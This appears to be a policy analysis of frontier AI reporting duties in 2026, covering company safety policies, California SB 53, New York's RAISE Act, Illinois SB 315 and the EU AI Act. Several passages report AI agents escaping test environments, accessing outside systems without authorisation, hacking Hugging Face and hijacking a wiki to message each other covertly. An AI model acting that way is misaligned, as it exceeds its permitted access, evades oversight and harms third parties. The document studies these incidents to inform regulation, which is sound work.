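Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem" in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while others continued. Anthropic loosened the promise in anticipation of this situation, which it concedes "has not yet arisen". It now separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole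 industry, which it won't commit to following alone.

Competition was not the only reason for the revision. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of the new version that its tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had definitely crossed a threshold. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest protections. It cited a RAND report's assessment that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Ambiguous tests would be a problem even for a company with no rivals, so the revision does not clearly prove the theory.

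The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saw the change as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Both accounts can be right. If the policy always included that warning, the original promise depended on what rivals did, and readers who took it as binding expected too much of it.

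The new policy makes explicit when Anthropic will delay. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while the lead lasts. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its protections match or exceed theirs. A player in an assurance game behaves this way. But Anthropic would need strong evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it often won't have enough. A law that required every developer to report its safeguards would provide some of that evidence.

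In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar provision to its Preparedness Framework, allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It committed to confirming first that the risks had really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and checking that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Because OpenAI can invoke this provision when a single rival is careless, and Anthropic's promise to match its competitors depends on all of them being careful, the least careful of the leading developers can lower the standard for the others.

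However, neither company used its rivals as a reason to publish less. OpenAI's clause requires an announcement, and Anthropic's revision added disclosures. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, which must give its overall assessment of the danger and acknowledge each redaction. This makes it harder to use the revisions as evidence for a reporting law. The companies cited competitors as their reason for loosening promises to delay or to build expensive protections, and a report is much less of a burden than a pause. Anthropic's new disclosures are limited, though, because it may redact trade secrets and must bring in an outside reviewer in only two cases. Either its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review, or a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions.

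### Why companies published bad news in 2026

Some companies went further and reported their own failures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models also went beyond their test environments. OpenAI's most serious incident happened in July 2026. Meta reported its incident in August, after the other two companies had reported theirs. One would expect that order in an assurance game, where each company is willing to disclose if the others do, but the first reports may simply have prompted Meta to check its own records.

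Another explanation is that developers could not count on keeping these incidents secret. A developer gains by hiding something only while nobody else finds out, and an organisation may well notice when an AI model breaks into its systems. Facts known only inside the company are a better test of whether developers disclose voluntarily. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public learned of those warnings from the newspaper. This is only one case, but it fits the theory's prediction.

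Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that reputation is a large part of what leads developers to adopt responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. If he is right, a developer that publishes alone does better than its score of 2 in the game. He has a stake in the claim and gives no figures. Companies that sell to businesses have high transparency scores, which lends some support to his point about customers but not to the one about recruits.

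Existing law also explains some of these disclosures. By 2026 the EU and California already required much of what appears in a system card, and Anthropic says it addresses those requirements partly through a separate compliance framework. Basu notes that Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but US securities law requires companies to describe material risks when they sell shares to the public. The best evidence of what developers disclose without being required to is therefore older, such as the scores that Wang and colleagues gave for the end of 2024.

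Companies may also have hoped that voluntary disclosure would keep regulation away, and it does not seem to have hurt their chances. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and the reports it calls for go to the company's own board committee, whereas in 2023 companies had promised to report to the public.

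Two weeks later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. That fear may be genuine, but a company with that control can also withhold findings that are merely embarrassing, and readers could not tell which kind it had removed.

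### Which developers want a law

Anthropic has made the clearest call for mandatory reporting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to embedded evaluators and called on governments to make other frontier companies do the same. These evaluators are outsiders with employee-like access who check a company's safety practices and report incidents. In November he proposed federal legislation based on five principles, the first of which was risk assessment requirements. Anthropic's scaling policy also recommends that third parties decide which developers must submit risk analyses and whether those analyses are good enough, with smaller companies exempt. Amodei's stated reason, that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, is close to the logic of the game.

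Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how frontier AI is regulated. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed that all developers slow down. A reporting law would also cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival that has never written a risk report. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse the company of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to its own advantage.

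These motives don't settle whether the law would be a good one. Even a developer that cared only about profit would want a rule that binds everyone if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. Motives matter more for the details, such as who counts as a frontier developer and what a company may redact. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is better evidence on those details than its chief executive's essays.

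Other developers have been less definite. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI later signed the accord, responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. The accord states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing an industry standards body. All of this falls well short of asking for a legal duty. A standards body could agree on common tests but could not bind a company that declined to join. In Seoul, even signing did not guarantee that a company would publish.

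## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California enacted the first state law requiring frontier AI developers to report risks in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of its definitions. All three laws require large frontier developers, including those that never signed a voluntary commitment, to publish how they handle severe risks and to report serious incidents to the state. None of the laws lets officials stop a release because the model looks dangerous.

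### Why states can act, and why they went first

States can regulate dangerous AI models under their police power, a general power to protect the health and safety of people within their borders. They use the same power to license doctors and inspect restaurants. Unlike Congress, they don't need the US Constitution to grant them a specific power before they pass a law. But Congress can displace state AI laws, and the Constitution limits how far a state can compel speech or burden trade with other states.

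A state also needs some connection to what it regulates, which is easy to show for a product people use over the internet. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. California has the closest connection, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

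California first tried to regulate frontier AI in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 would have gone well beyond reporting by requiring developers to be able to shut down their models and barring them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, so its lighter duties probably mattered more to him than the threshold.

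After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* proposed an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, explains that because companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then check their claims. The approach responds to a legislative dilemma, since acting early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A reporting law is less risky than a licensing law because, even if it prevents no harm, it produces evidence that can inform the next law.

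California's legislature found in SB 53 that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because voluntary reports were not "consistent and sufficient", according to the text that AGORA reproduces. New York's legislature adopted the finding almost word for word.

The California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as sponsors of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Newsom wanted California to shape policy elsewhere, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the signing statement quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, told reporters, including Capitol News Illinois, that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", and he blamed special interests for their failure to do so.

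### What SB 53 requires

Almost every duty in SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
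- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere doesn't count. Harms that build up over many small incidents, such as a million minor frauds, don't count either.

A large developer's safety framework must cover ten topics, including its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. The statute doesn't set the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous. It also doesn't stop a developer from loosening a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as the developer publishes the change and its reasons.

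**Model report.** Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A small developer's report need only give a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. None of these items describes a danger, and only large developers must add anything about catastrophic risk. A system card that contains the required information is enough, so companies that already published good ones had little more to do.

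A large developer must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. This covers only the assessments that the developer has made. The developer also writes the framework that requires those assessments, so a company with an undemanding framework will have less to report.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 that shows why states want this information. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents with the usual safeguards off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which a law limited to released models would not have covered.

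Every frontier developer, large or small, must report incidents within 15 days. On the form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. Developers send the 24-hour report to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, so the Office of Emergency Services may learn of it later than the people responding. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office only has to review those from developers.

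**Misleading statements.** No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as official filings. It doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

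**Confidentiality.** A developer decides what to redact from the documents it publishes, within the grounds the statute permits, and the statute provides no procedure for approving or challenging its redactions. The legislature exempted incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records law because disclosing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials may still share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies.

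California lets a developer follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own, but breaking the federal rule then violates California law. The developer doesn't have to report the same incident under two systems, and the state can still punish violations. This option covers only incident reporting, so the developer would still have to produce the framework and model reports that California requires.

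**Employees.** SB 53 also protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger or has broken the Act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the protected disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

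This protection matters because the penalty clause is narrow. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and only against large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it, although a dismissed employee could still sue. A more general law might provide a penalty, but the drafters evidently preferred to spare smaller companies.

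### How New York and Illinois changed the model

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's and California's frameworks and model reports as identical. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. By then, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the three laws amounted to "essentially a national framework".

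| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, with incident reports also going to the attorney general |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
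| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Three months, or another that the developer sets | Three months, or another that the office accepts | Three months, or another that the agency accepts |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First official summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

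The shorter deadline will probably speed up reports to California too. Suppose a developer offers a model in all three states and, on a Monday morning, has good reason to believe that the model has been involved in a critical safety incident. The developer must report to New York and Illinois by Thursday morning, but has until the Tuesday of the third week to report to California. Since it will already have written the report, it has little reason to delay sending it to California, unless it hopes to learn something reassuring in the meantime.

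New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, a phrase California's statute lacks. The difference matters because many frameworks are vague, and New York's attorney general can at least argue in court that a vague one doesn't comply.

Registration is the larger innovation. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement must list the developer's business names, addresses, main owners and three contacts for officials. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which will help outsiders tell whom the law covers. The Act gives the office no grounds to reject a complete filing, so registration differs from a licence. Companies must also pay a share of the state's costs of running the scheme, and New York can use this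 money to hire specialists. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains a very similar scheme.

New York's office can also write rules, including new requirements to report or publish information. For example, it could require developers to send it their frameworks, or to follow up an incident report with what they later learned. California's office has no comparable power, so the legislature usually has to pass another bill to fix a weakness in SB 53.

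Illinois's main addition is an annual audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls one of the law's most distinctive features.

1. The developer hires an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor sees all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company may insist that it reads them on the premises and takes no copies.
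3. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

This is an improvement because an outsider can compare what the company published with what it redacted. But the auditor checks compliance with the section on frameworks and model reports, not the separate section on incident reporting. The auditor also doesn't have to judge whether the company's thresholds are sensible, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework. The statute entitles officials only to the redacted report, so for the most sensitive findings Illinois has to trust an auditor that the developer chose and paid.

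The states also differ in how they treat federal rules. In New York, a developer that follows an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule must send the state a copy of each report when it sends the report to the federal government. Illinois would let a federal rule substitute for the whole Act, but only if that rule also requires equivalent independent audits.

### Sharing reports between states

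When one state requires a developer to publish its framework, people in every state can read it on the company's website. Confidential reports stay with the agency that received them, so two states could each have reports that reveal a pattern only when combined. A state without its own law would have no reports.

Of the three states, New York has the most freedom to share what it receives. Its office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, considering the severity of the incident and the need for coordination. California and Illinois let officials send incident reports to the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but their statutes don't mention other states or give similar permission for internal-use summaries. If New York shares and the others don't, information will mostly go from New York to the other two.

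Narayan proposes that New York send reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already share. This is practical because New York's AI office is part of its financial regulator, and the state would not need a new law. But the platform would protect reports only in transit. New York exempts reports it sends to other governments from its own public-records law, but that exemption doesn't bind other states. A journalist could request a report from the receiving state, and that state's exemptions would determine whether it stayed secret. Before sending a report, New York would want a written confidentiality agreement and probably legal advice on whether the other state could keep to it.

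New York's own exemption also contains a small drafting error. It covers internal-use summaries filed under section 1421, although the duty to file them is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption as intended, but a developer about to submit its most sensitive material would rather not depend on that.

### What has happened so far

California's law has been in force since January 2026. The public can read companies' frameworks and model reports, but can't read their incident reports or internal-use summaries, or find out how many were filed in the law's first 11 months. The first anonymised summary of incidents is due only from 1 January 2027. From that date, the attorney general must also report on disclosures from employees, and the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

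The Carnegie report from November 2026 is the fullest assessment of SB 53, and it is sympathetic. It calls the law a critical first step and notes that risks that were hypothetical when it passed, such as models breaking into outside databases, have since occurred. It says California must still strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials have yet to settle basic questions, such as how detailed a framework should be and how to sort the incident reports they receive.

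Singer also helped to write the *California Report*, so this is partly an assessment of the approach by its designers. Two contributors have since joined companies that the law covers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, went to OpenAI. A third, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which suggests that the office is acquiring expertise, although one appointment is not much evidence of how many staff it has available to read the reports.

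More is known about New York's preparations. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that the office's first full-time employee would be its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had headed compliance at an AI security company. Enforcement was then a little over three months away. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit, which EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes as separate from the office that receives the reports.

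New York also plans to do some of its own model testing. Hochul announced a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million. Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, reported that it would conduct independent testing of frontier AI and train safety experts. Running its own tests would make the state harder to mislead, but the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the centre unreleased models, or versions of released models without their safeguards, so the centre may be unable to run the most important tests.

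### Is a narrow law enough?

One argument for a narrow law is that it is easier to pass. California's governor vetoed the broad bill, but the narrow one became law, and two more states enacted similar laws within ten months. Narrow laws also keep compliance costs down, because the main duties fall on a few very rich companies, most of which were already writing the required documents, and a developer can use largely the same framework in every state. If a legislature regrets a reporting duty, it can repeal it without having committed developers to particular engineering choices.

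The critics' strongest point is that hardly anyone checks the reports. SB 53 gives government bodies few means to verify what companies claim, although the Carnegie report describes it as empowering them to do so. The statute gives them no power to inspect a model or demand the test results behind a summary, and it requires no audit. The attorney general could obtain documents by suing, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation, which in practice would have to come from an employee, a journalist or the company's own mistake.

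The reports aren't very standardised either, despite the legislature's finding. SB 53 standardises the headings, but each developer still chooses its own tests and the level of risk it considers worrying, so two companies can both comply and still produce reports that are impossible to compare.

Even so, required reports that nobody checks are more useful than voluntary ones. A published claim gives employees something specific to contradict, and a false one can now lead to a penalty. A developer that stopped publishing would be breaking the law, whereas in 2024 it would have lost a few points in a transparency ranking. SB 53 therefore does a fair amount to deter silence and lies, but much less to deter a developer from running weak tests and reporting the results accurately and completely.

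Legislators seem to have accepted part of the criticism. Illinois added its audit requirement less than a year after SB 53 became law. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal to require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models, and potentially limit the computing power they use. Its backers proposed it before the first RAISE Act had taken effect. The audits would directly address the problem of checking what developers report. Limits on computing power would revive the sort of argument that defeated SB 1047, and might lose the audits some votes.

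### How state statutes answer the five questions

Any state legislature can impose a reporting duty if the governor signs the bill or the legislature overrides a veto. The duty can begin quickly, as in California, where SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it. New York allowed a year from the first signature, and Illinois's framework and audit requirements will take almost 18 months to take effect.

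A state can require documents about models a developer has never released, as well as those it sells. In principle, a state could also require particular tests, but none of these three states has done so.

The attorney general can sue a large developer that refuses to report and seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Failing to register in New York or Illinois costs another $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a minor expense for a company with revenue above $500 million. The embarrassment of operating unlawfully in a state where the company has customers and staff may be a stronger deterrent.

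Because three states have similar laws, most of the duties would remain in force if one state repealed its law. Congress could override all three at once. SB 53 also has its own weakness, because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency. If such a contract required the developer to keep information about a military model secret, the developer would not have to report that information to California.

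## The European Union's reporting duty

Unlike their counterparts in the three American states, European officials can examine a frontier model themselves and can make a company withdraw it. But the EU's AI Act describes the reporting duty in only a few general sentences, and most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers the worst incidents of 2026.

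### What the Act requires

The heaviest duties fall on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A provider is the company that puts a model on the market, and systemic risk means, roughly, that the model is capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10^25 operations. The relevant articles, reproduced as amended in July 2026 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, also let the Commission designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. A developer that trains a powerful model with less computation could therefore still be covered.

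Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The notice can be due months before release, because developers plan their training runs in advance. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

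Article 55 then imposes four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and other security failures, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Because the Act requires testing as well as reporting, a developer can't lawfully skip tests to avoid a bad result, which partly answers the objection that reporting laws discourage testing.

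However, Article 55 doesn't list the tests or set the number of days after which a delay is undue. It also doesn't require the provider to send its risk assessment to anyone before release. Under Article 53, the provider must keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to the AI Office on request.

### What companies promise by signing the code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in these gaps. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted it over about nine months. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described that chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code.

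A signatory first writes a safety framework. The framework must set out the levels of risk the company will accept, the protections it will add as a model approaches each level, and when it expects its models to reach that level. It must also name who inside the company is responsible. The company sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework, and reviews the framework at least once a year.

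The next document is the model report, which the AI Office should normally have by the time the model goes on sale. In it, the company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions it would no longer be acceptable. The company must also describe its evaluations and, for each relevant one, include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. These examples help readers judge whether a test was hard enough, which they can't tell from a score alone. The company must usually bring in independent evaluators too, although the code makes exceptions, such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe.

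The public sees much less of this than the regulator. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. California relies more on publication. The European approach reveals less to rivals, but customers also have less information to compare. It also depends heavily on the AI Office reading what it receives.

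The code sets a deadline for reporting an incident based on the type of harm. The deadline runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved.

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
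| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has longer to report a death than a hack. Presumably the drafters thought that a hack may still be spreading, while it can take time to work out whether a chatbot contributed to somebody's death.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must describe the chain of events, the model's role in it, the root cause and what they have done in response. They update their first report every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final version within 60 days after that. For example, a company might learn on 1 March that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and resolve the matter on 20 April. If it uses all the time allowed, it files its first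 report on 6 March, an update on 3 April and the final report on 19 June.

A company might worry that such a detailed report would be used against it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This assurance is much weaker than a safe harbour, because it does not prevent the Commission from fining the company over what the report reveals, or a victim from suing.

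### What a company that refuses to sign must show

Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Article 55 still binds Meta, and the Act requires it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that hasn't signed the code could still use it as a benchmark, by comparing its own measures with those in the code and explaining the differences. The guidelines also warn that such a company may get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works.

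Refusing to sign the code still gives a company some freedom. Article 55 does not include the code's deadlines in days or its promise to submit a model report at release. If Meta took 20 days to report a cyberattack, it could argue that the delay was not undue, and the Commission would have to show otherwise. A signatory that took 20 days would have broken the code. That would not automatically breach the Act, but the company could no longer cite the code as evidence of compliance.

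Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company has complied with the Act either. The Act formally presumes conformity only for companies that follow a harmonised European standard, and until one exists, signatories may only "rely on" the code to show that they comply. The code also lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the most important judgement. But a lax framework is harder to defend in Europe than in California, because the AI Office can ask for the evidence behind it.

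### What the Commission can do

The Commission could do little to enforce these duties until August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press.

It now has four main powers, which are set out in Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act.

1. It can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
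2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the model's programming interface and, where necessary, to source code.
3. It can require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has brought to light, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
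4. It can fine a provider, in the case of a large company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Besides the underlying failure, a company can be fined for intentionally or negligently ignoring a request, refusing access to a model, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. In the two-developer game, this gives a developer more reason to answer once officials have asked a question, but it does less to raise the chance that they will ask the right one.

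The size of its staff limits the Commission's ability to use these powers. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Forty people are probably enough to read a dozen companies' reports closely, but not to repeat all their tests.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under the Act, a malfunction is a serious incident if it leads "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This summary comes from the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), which was discussing draft guidance on the parallel duty for high-risk AI systems.

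This definition suits a medical device better than a frontier model. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers and copies some files, nobody has died and the servers still work. Officials could call it serious harm to property, or a breach of data-protection law if the files contained personal data, but neither is certain. The code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches covers the case much more clearly. But "cybersecurity breach" isn't one of the Act's four outcomes, and a voluntary code can't amend the Act. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the criteria for reporting are among the questions the code leaves open.

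OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how much room this leaves. The company reported its agents' July breach of Hugging Face to the AI Office. But it filed no formal report on an earlier episode involving RubyGems, an online software registry, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which cites a Commission spokesperson. Independent security researchers disclosed that episode in September, saying that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

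Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third episode, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language website and used it to send each other messages. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. But The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that it had. The incident dated from the spring, but the spokesperson would not say when the report arrived.

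Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. That reading is defensible, because the legislature wrote "serious" and, for infrastructure, "irreversible", and an office with a few dozen safety staff would struggle if every company reported every strange thing its agents did. But the AI Office missed a warning two months before the Hugging Face breach if the researchers' account of RubyGems is correct, and very little if OpenAI's is. Officials can't tell which account is correct without details that OpenAI holds. This favours a low threshold for a short first report, with a full investigation only for incidents that turn out to matter.

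### Whether testing is exempt

Even a serious incident may fall outside the Act if it happens during testing, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research before release from the definition of a general-purpose model.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the think tank cep sees no clear duty to report the July breach, because the model was unreleased, the evaluation was internal, and the incident-reporting duty applies to providers of models already on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, took a similar view in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent has been put into service because it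 escaped from a test.

The Commission disagrees. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, quotes an official who accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official said the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

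The Commission's side has better arguments than the virus. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body for small technology companies, pointed out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. As worded, the exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, so it doesn't protect tests of one already on sale. The unreleased model might not be protected either. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so if the two shared a pre-training run, the release of GPT-5.6 Sol could count as the release of both. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development", which would make little sense if the duty began only at release.

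Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. The exception therefore does not seem to cover the agents' attack on Hugging Face, which nobody intended.

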